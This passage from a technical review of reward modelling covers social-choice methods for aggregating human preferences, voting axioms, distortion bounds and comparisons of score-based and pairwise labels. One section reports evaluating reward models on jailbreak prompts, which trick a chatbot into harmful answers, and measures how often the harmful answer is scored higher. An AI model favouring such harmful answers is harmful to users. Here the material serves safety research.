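Procaccia and colleagues chose the experiment to produce a reversal, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. They doubt that ordinary descriptions of Paris would divide so neatly into topics. The three preferences also form a cycle, which makes the order unusually easy to change. Halpern and colleagues point out that the weighted method still requires someone to decide when two answers count as close, since closeness depends on the embedding.

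The weights also wouldn't put A ahead in the paraphrase example. If A had half the total weight and B and C a quarter each, C would still be above the one-eighth limit and B would still lead. The guarantee assumes that people's rewards change smoothly with distance, so annotators should be almost indifferent between near-duplicates. It doesn't cover paraphrases that are close in the embedding but contain an obvious flaw.

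### Differences the reward model can't see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator received.

They studied the second kind in HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Standard training mixes the two without marking which is which. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

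| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise not specified in either set of instructions. In a quarter of cases, the harmful answer's helpfulness outweighed its harm.

They also trained reward models to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. In one version, differences between answers explained 89 percent of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels and 77 percent for the harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent for a mixture of the two. A drop like this can alert a developer to hidden differences. In another version, scoring each answer by a pessimistic estimate from its range cut the failure rate on jailbreaks from 32.1 to 13.4 percent without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

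Pooling also gives annotators a reason to misreport. In the paraphrase example, people who want A to win already choose it in direct comparisons, so they can't help it much more there. But they can pretend to prefer the clumsy C to B. If enough of them do this to push B's share against C below 65 percent, A regains the lead.

### Broad acceptance or majority support

Borda scores can reasonably be defended. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two of five people prefer red to green to blue, and the other three prefer blue to red to green. Red wins seven of its ten comparisons and blue wins six, so red has the higher score, although three of the five people put blue first. The paper presents this result as counterintuitive, but red is a sensible choice for a group that has to share one colour, because nobody puts it last, while two people put blue last.

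Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majority support. The usual criticism is that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that it will disappoint not only minorities but also large groups that strongly prefer a particular style. The defence also depends on a fair set of competing answers. Red wins because it beats green five times out of five, and without green, blue would win.

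Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice changes the result. Each answer's score is then the number of rivals it beats, which is called the Copeland rule. Blue wins the colour example, and A wins the paraphrase example because it beats two rivals and B beats one. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects reduce votes to majority labels and treat minority votes as noise.

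Majority labels keep A in the lead but discard the size of each majority. A 55 percent share becomes 100 percent, erasing the 45 percent who preferred B, and a 90 percent share also becomes 100 percent. The reward gaps therefore no longer reflect how divided people were, and depend instead on the penalty for large rewards or on when training stops. The method also remains sensitive to duplicates. In the Paris example, each topic beats one other, but copying the food answer gives art a second win and puts it first.

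Collecting one label per pair has a similar effect, since every observed share is then 0 or 100 percent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that standard training respects majorities under this condition. But on a close pair, a single label often differs from the population's majority. If the true split is 55 to 45, this happens 45 percent of the time.

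### Voting axioms and limited reward models

Voting theorists judge such methods by axioms, requirements that any reasonable method should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Majority consistency requires that if a single order agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that order, the rewards follow it. The rewards in the paraphrase example violate majority consistency, since the majorities give the order A, B, C and the rewards give B, A, C.

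For rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, the standard loss can violate both unanimity and majority consistency. Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels restores majority consistency but not unanimity. Sometimes no weighted sum can match every majority preference, so the trained reward has to contradict at least one. Majority labels don't show whether 51 or 100 percent of people agreed, so the reward may contradict a unanimous preference.

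More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer.

In one of their examples, the choice of answers causes the failure. Suppose a single annotator cares mostly about accuracy and a little about detail. Answer F is as accurate as G but far more detailed, while H is slightly more accurate than G and slightly less detailed. The annotator prefers F to H to G. If the size of the reward model's feature weights is limited, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail, because two of the three comparisons involve large differences in detail. The model then ranks G above H, although the annotator prefers H. With several annotators, this can happen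 without an explicit limit, because their disagreements also penalise large weights.

The remedy they analyse is to choose better comparisons. Under suitable assumptions, the standard loss satisfies unanimity for weighted-sum rewards if the differences between paired answers are all the same size and point equally often in every direction of the feature space, but it can still violate majority consistency. Real answers won't meet these conditions exactly, but a developer can get closer by adding pairs that differ in a neglected quality.

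Ge and colleagues also propose a different method that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer that beats the most others by majority vote, among those the features allow in that place, and it never overrules a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that, on synthetic and real preferences, violates the axioms less often than the standard fit.

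### What win shares can't reveal

All these methods use only how often each answer wins, so they can miss how much people care, as in the 70–30 example. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the average reward has no upper limit, even with two annotators and two answers. In one population, both annotators value B 0.69 more than A, so each chooses A a third of the time. In another, one annotator values B 6.91 more than A and almost never chooses A, while the other values B 0.69 less than A and chooses A two-thirds of the time. A's overall share is again a third, so the data are identical, but B's average advantage is 0.69 in the first population and 3.11 in the second.

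This is because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. Once someone chooses B almost every time, valuing B even more hardly changes their choices. The first annotator's preference in the second population can therefore grow without limit, and the other's needs only a tiny adjustment to keep the share at a third. No method that uses only win shares can come close to the average reward in every such case.

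Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can cost. They assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that the person chooses $y$ over $z$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u_y-u_z)\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the answer it picks, in the worst case.

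Suppose $\beta=5$ and 20 percent of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80 percent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every answer, including A, then wins almost exactly half its comparisons. A's average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08, but the win shares don't reflect this difference. With many answers to choose from, a method that relies on win shares will probably miss A and achieve only 40 percent of the highest possible average utility.

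For one comparison per person, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 2.53 at $\beta=5$. Choosing the answer with the highest Borda score has a distortion of at most the square of this, or 6.4. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

The losses can be far worse when further training also has to keep the chatbot close to the original model. Suppose, again with $\beta=5$, that 95 percent of people value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 5 percent value B at 1 and the other two at 0. A has an average utility of 0.19 and B of 0.05, and A beats B 69 percent of the time. But B beats C 5.6 percent of the time, while A beats C only 4.2 percent of the time. If C appears more than about 28 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C dominate and B gets a higher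 reward than A. This does no harm if the chatbot can switch to C, which has the highest reward. But if the original model almost never produces C, the penalty for moving away from that model limits the chatbot to A and B, and training picks B.

In the general version of this example, the loss grows exponentially with $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues note that including many copies of C would have the same effect as comparing C more often. They also warn that Chatbot Arena's ranking, which uses the same kind of fit, may partly reflect which models the site pairs, because it deliberately collects more votes on new and highly ranked models.

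### Optimising preferences without a reward

Some methods avoid these problems by not reducing comparisons to one number per answer. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then searches for a chatbot whose answers would be preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any other chatbot. For a single prompt, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for choosing among the answers.

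In the paraphrase example, the lottery always chooses A, with or without C, because A beats both rivals. In the Paris example, no answer beats both others, so the lottery picks romance and food about 42 percent of the time each and art about 15 percent. If an exact copy of the food answer were added, the two would split food's 42 percent and the other percentages would stay the same.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from single comparisons, however unevenly the developer samples the pairs. The guarantee still holds when the chatbot has to stay close to the original model, as long as it is measured against other chatbots that stay equally close.

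The lottery still has weaknesses. Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-duplicate answer can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. Training is also more complicated, since the chatbot has to compete against versions of itself instead of maximising a fixed score. And the lottery always follows a 55 percent majority, so the other 45 percent never get the calculation they prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that represents groups in proportion to their size instead.

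## Reward models trained on scores, on comparisons and on both

A developer with a set of prompts and answers must decide whether to collect scores, comparisons or both. The choice biases the reward only if the two kinds of label differ by more than random error and the reward model learns the difference.

### Different labels for the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover had crowd workers judge 500 pairs of short answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen workers rated single answers from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the pairs and could call them equal. The researchers combined three workers' labels for each item and turned the ratings into preferences. The results, as shares of all pairs, were:

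| | Compared as equal | A preferred | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| A rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| B rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats disagreed on 59.4 percent of the pairs that people judged. (The paper's introduction gives 58 percent for people, but its tables show that this figure belongs to the AI annotator, GPT-3.5 Turbo.) Most of the disagreement involved ties, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner in 45.0 percent of pairs. The higher-rated answer lost the direct comparison in only 14.2 percent of pairs. But both formats named a winner in just 41.5 percent of pairs, and they contradicted each other in about a third of those.

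The format probably did not cause most of this disagreement. The raters and the comparers were different people, although Zhao and colleagues describe the study as using the same annotators for both formats. People also disagree within one format. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1 percent of the time, and random labels in the same proportions would agree about 56 percent of the time. Two panels of three should agree more than one worker does with a panel, so the format may have had some effect, but these labels are too noisy to show how much.

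A further test has the same weakness. The researchers collected 1-to-7 ratings of both answers side by side, and on 58 percent of pairs these implied a different preference from the separate ratings. The researchers suggest that annotators attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. But they didn't repeat the separate ratings, and a second round might have differed from the first nearly as often.

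Although GPT-3.5's labels came from a single annotator, its scores and comparisons disagreed on 58 percent of pairs. They favored opposite answers on only 8.9 percent of pairs, and the other disagreements involved a tie in one format. Many of the ties arose because the procedure recorded "equal" whenever GPT-3.5 changed its choice after the answers swapped places.

Some of the workers' explanations suggest a real effect of format. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with a long list of rules. Neither answer contained a blank. Raters gave the plainer answer a 4 and the longer one a 2, mostly for breaking the rules. Two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of them found the plainer one "kind of boring". Annotators may check a single answer against the instructions, but they need some other reason to choose between two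 flawed ones. But this is one example, and the paper's abstract describes a different tendency, in which raters favour dense answers and comparers favour accurate ones.

Neither the comparisons nor the ratings favoured longer answers in this data. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and answers with the top rating were no longer than those rated 3. The researchers had capped answers at 128 tokens, which left little room for padding.

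In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) tested whether direct comparisons and orderings derived from scores could come from the same set of win shares. They used data from six of Shah and colleagues' crowdsourcing tasks, such as guessing ages and judging taglines. Their test, which doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, measures the gap between the two sets of win shares, then shuffles the judgments between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large. With 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 derived ones, this happened in 0.3 percent of shuffles, so the test rejected the hypothesis that both came from the same win shares. The same test found no change in the relative strength of European football teams between two seasons, which shows that it doesn't always reject.

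The two kinds of label therefore differ by more than chance, at least for those tasks. But a difference in win shares needn't be a bias, since random errors also pull them towards 50 percent without changing the order. Shah and colleagues had already found more errors in the scores than in the comparisons, which could explain the whole result. The shuffling also treats judgments as independent, although each worker supplied several, so the evidence may be somewhat weaker than 0.3 percent implies.

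### Each format's model wins in its own format

Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-3.5's labels because they had too few human labels. One model was trained on 24,600 ratings with a squared-error loss, and another on 46,500 comparisons, excluding ties, with the pairwise loss. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. Judges evaluated the selected answers against those from an older OpenAI model, using either comparisons or ratings.

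When people compared the answers, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9 percent of the time, the ratings model's pick won 39.2 percent and the comparisons model's pick won 45.1 percent. When people rated the answers, the ratings model's picks gained 5.0 points over random answers and the comparisons model's gained 4.3. Each reward model looks better when judges use the format it was trained on, which the researchers call evaluation inconsistency.

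The human results support only half of that. The comparisons model has a clear lead when people compare, but a lead of 0.7 points for the ratings model is well within chance, since each win rate has a standard error of up to two points. The reversal is much clearer when GPT-3.5 is the judge. The team repeated the experiment with a smaller reward model, RoBERTa-Large, and also tried turning the ratings into comparisons so that both data sets could use the pairwise loss. The win rates were:

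| GPT-3.5's task as judge | Trained on ratings, squared error | Trained on ratings turned into comparisons, pairwise loss | Trained on comparisons, pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | 43.9% | 45% | 47.3% |
| Rate | 47.7% | 46% | 42.0% |

The reversal remains in the last two columns, which use the same loss. This suggests that it comes mainly from the labels rather than from how training uses them. The most likely explanation is label bias. GPT-3.5 probably has somewhat different biases when it rates than when it compares. A reward model learns the biases in its training labels, and GPT-3.5 then favors the same biases as a judge. People don't share all of them, which would explain the weaker result with human judges.

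The effect also shrank when the researchers trained Alpaca further on the selected answers instead of showing them directly to the judges. The comparisons model then led by 1.3 points when GPT-3.5 compared answers, and the ratings model led by 1.0 point when GPT-3.5 rated them.

A developer can't determine which format is better by testing with only one of them. If the final test consists of comparisons, as most chatbot tests do, a reward model trained on comparisons has an advantage that may be unrelated to the quality of its answers.

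### A matched experiment

HelpSteer2-Preference allows a closer test, since the same prompts and answers have both human ratings and human comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench in 2024. The overall score is the average of the four categories, in percent:

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
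|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Pairwise loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then pairwise loss | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin loss | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

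The best model trained on ratings alone and the best trained on comparisons alone differ by 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format doesn't matter much, as long as training uses all the information in the labels, including preference strength.

The 1.5-point gap between regression and the plain pairwise loss could come from bias, tuning or chance. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so each overall score has a standard error of about half a point, not counting variation between training runs. Each score comes from a single run. When Xie and colleagues repeated a comparison of two losses with five random seeds, on much smaller models, the gain varied enough between seeds that a single pair of runs could easily be off by a point. Wang and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and used a higher one for the plain pairwise loss than for the others.

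The training data weren't perfectly matched either. The team dropped disputed pairs and near-ties from the comparisons, leaving 6,766 pairs for training. A regression model can still learn from the ratings of answers in a near-tie.

The category scores don't show one consistent bias. The plain pairwise loss scores four points below regression on safety but two points above it on reasoning. Adding a margin closes the gap on safety, turns the lead on reasoning into a one-point deficit and leaves the overall score unchanged. RewardBench checks only which answer gets the higher reward, so it can't detect the inflated reward gaps that margins and scaling produce. Two models with the same score can therefore differ in how accurate their rewards are.

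The benefit of combining the formats is more convincing because it appears with all three losses. Starting from the regression model raised the score by 1.2 points for the plain loss, 1.5 for the margin loss and 1.0 for the scaled loss. However, only the scaled loss improved on the regression model itself. Wang and colleagues think the two data sets contain complementary information. A simpler explanation is that a model that can already score answers is a better starting point than one that can't. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

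They then reached 94.1 by extrapolation, moving the model's parameters further in the direction training had taken them from the regression model. They tried 28 distances and chose one. If they chose it by its RewardBench score, the gain of 0.4 points could be luck.

The choice of loss had no visible effect when the team trained chatbots directly on the comparisons. Chatbots trained with the plain, margin and scaled losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts where an AI judge scores the answers. The reinforcement learning method mattered far more, since chatbots trained with the same reward model scored 58.6 with one method and 85.0 with another.

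### What newer benchmarks add

High scores on RewardBench don't carry over to newer tests. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* (2026) also gives an average that excludes RewardBench, because some of that benchmark's test data has leaked into training sets. The paper reports these accuracies on RewardBench and three other tests: human preferences and verifiable correctness from the PPE benchmark, and RMB, which includes picking the best of several answers.

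| Reward model | Trained on | RewardBench | PPE preferences | PPE correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Comparisons | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Ratings | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | Comparisons | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |

These models differ in size and data, so the table can't show which format is better. One model trained on comparisons scores 12 points higher than another on RewardBench but 10 or more points lower on PPE. With differences that large, the gaps between losses on HelpSteer2-Preference are weak evidence of which loss gives the most accurate reward in general.

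A model's benchmark score can also depend on who labelled the benchmark. Wang and colleagues investigated why Skywork's model beat theirs by 5.7 points on Chat-Hard. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts labelled by humans, but Skywork's led by 11 to 19 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgments, so its model may simply be better at predicting them.

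### Whether the better answer is any good

A reward model trained only on comparisons doesn't learn absolute quality, because the pairwise loss depends only on differences between rewards. A regression model trained on ratings can learn that both answers to a prompt are bad.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators could mark both answers as too poor to compare, but Wang and colleagues excluded those judgments because the pairwise loss cannot use them. Their final reward model, which was trained on comparisons last, gave RewardBench answers rewards between −33.5 and 2.65, and no number in that range marks an answer as good enough. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer can therefore use it to discard every training example that scores below 3, but can use the pairwise model only to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt.

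Reinforcement learning often doesn't need rewards to have a fixed zero point. In the method that worked best for Wang and colleagues, the chatbot writes four answers to a prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. Adding a constant to all four rewards therefore doesn't change the comparison.

The size of the reward gaps doesn't cancel, and it can mislead across prompts because it measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. Suppose 75 percent of annotators pick the correct answer to a question about drug doses, because the error is hard to spot, and 90 percent pick the funnier of two jokes. The reward gaps are 1.10 and 2.20, so training gives twice as much extra reward for the funnier joke as for the correct dose.

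Ratings measure absolute quality only as accurately as annotators judge it. In *Peering Through Preferences*, about 80 percent of the answers from Alpaca, a weak chatbot even in 2023, scored above the middle of the scale, and people gave many of them a perfect 7. A regression model trained on those ratings would learn to score answers just as generously.

### Labels between better and worse

Several methods keep more information than which answer won. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turn each grade into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1. On a five-point scale, "better" is 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, and so on down to 0. Training then uses $Z$ as a soft label. Afsharrad and colleagues criticised such labels for relying on guessed numbers. Liu and colleagues would address this by defining the numbers in the annotation guidelines, where "slightly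 better", for example, would mean that 75 percent of the population would prefer this answer. They assume only that labels are right on average, so that the mean of $Z$ equals the true win share.

If that holds, finer labels reduce random error without causing bias. If 80 percent of people prefer A and there are two options, 80 percent of labels are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. With a tie option, the same average can come from 60 percent wins and 40 percent ties, which lowers the variance to 0.06. With five options, it can come from 80 percent "slightly better" and 20 percent "better", which lowers the variance to 0.01. The best-fitting reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39, in all three cases.

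Liu and colleagues tested labels with two, three and five options, as well as labels giving the exact win share, which only simulated annotators can supply. Reward models trained on finer labels were more accurate, both on data like the training set and on different data. In another experiment, replacing some of the clear preferences with ties also helped, even though the total number of examples stayed the same.

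Real annotators may not satisfy the assumption, because they would have to predict other people's choices. If they all say "slightly better" about an answer that 90 percent of people prefer, the reward gap is 1.10 instead of 2.20. The earlier 60–40 example, where the minority is emphatic, violates the assumption more seriously. The average label there is 0.45, so B gets the higher reward although most people prefer A.

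### A distribution over scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* changes what the reward model produces. The model reads an answer and gives a probability to each score from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that the underlying language model already assigns to those digits. Training on a comparison maximises the chance that a score drawn for the preferred answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer:

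$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_A(s)\sum_{t<s}p_B(t).$$

If A has a 60 percent chance of a 7 and a 40 percent chance of a 5, and B is certain to get a 6, A beats B with probability 0.6. The final reward is the average score, here 6.2 for A and 6 for B. A wide or two-peaked distribution can also indicate model uncertainty or disagreement among annotators.

Scoring answers from 1 to 9 doesn't by itself make the scores measure absolute quality, because scores of 9 and 8 satisfy this loss as well as scores of 2 and 1 do. Any absolute meaning has to come from the instructions and from what the language model already associates with the digits. The researchers therefore label some answers good, normal or bad, and training shifts probability for those answers towards scores of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively.

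In a matched test with a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the new loss with the ordinary pairwise loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. Adding the quality labels raised the average on the three newer tests only from 68.5 to 68.9, and lowered the RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. The researchers blame the labels, most of which an AI produced and people lightly corrected.

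The quality labels did more for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The average mismatch fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. They also helped more on role-playing conversations, where the annotation was more careful:

| Training method | Role-play data only | With added general comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Margin loss | 64.2 | 67.9 |
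| Score distribution | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Score distribution with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The score is an average of four measures, such as how often the top-scoring answer is good. The distribution alone scores only slightly higher than the margin loss. Most of the further gain comes from training the model on which answers are good and which are bad, information that comparisons can't provide.

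### Comparisons for order, scores for scale

Zhao and colleagues combine the two formats before training. They use the experts' comparisons of Chinese paintings to set the order, and the ratings to fix the scale. Their anchors are paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. The method estimates each painting's quality $q$ from the comparisons, repeatedly pulls the anchors towards their ratings, and then converts every $q$ into a score between 1 and 5:

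$$1+4\,\sigma(aq+b),$$

with $a$ and $b$ chosen to fit the anchors.

Two methods of estimating $q$, including Davidson's model for ties, ordered 98.5 percent of pairs the same way. Their scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them. The anchors stabilise the scale, but both methods use the same comparisons and anchors, so their agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right.

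The team then trained an AI model to score paintings, using its own judgments of about 3,000 other paintings instead of human labels. Before this training, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.504 with the experts' combined scores. The team compared three kinds of training label. The correlation rose to 0.557 with the model's raw scores, 0.628 with majority votes from its comparisons, and 0.709 with scores converted from its comparisons.

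The test favours the third method, because the experts' combined scores come from a similar procedure. Its correlation with the experts' plain average ratings was 0.621, still higher than the other two methods achieved. More than half of its lead over majority votes came from a loss weight that reduced the influence of near-ties. Without that weight, its correlation with the combined scores was 0.660.

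This training step doesn't use ratings as anchors either. It stretches the estimated qualities over a fixed range, so the best painting in the training set gets about 4.8 and the worst about 1.2, however good or bad they are. The result only resembles the absolute scale that the human version recovers from the experts' ratings.

Scores and comparisons can also contradict each other within one training set. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score and compare both videos of robots at work and answers to questions about those videos. The scores reversed the order given by the comparisons on 20 percent of pairs. The team trusted the comparisons, which matched human judgments better, and changed the scores as little as possible to remove every reversal. For example, if the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best and their scores in that order are 1,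 3, 2 and 5, the method averages the 3 and the 2 and rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5.

Training on the edited scores raised the overall result from 77.1 to 78.0 for a model with 4 billion parameters, but only from 77.2 to 77.5 for one with 8 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model from an earlier project, trained only on scores, was the best at scoring robot videos, with 78.0 against 75.6 for the combined model of the same size. But it picked the right result in only 60.9 percent of video comparisons, against 80.8 percent for the combined model. As with Bansal and colleagues' reward models, training in one format helped most on tests in that format.

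The team proves that its edits, before rounding, can only bring the scores closer to the truth if the comparisons give the true order. If the comparisons share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the edits would copy it into the scores.
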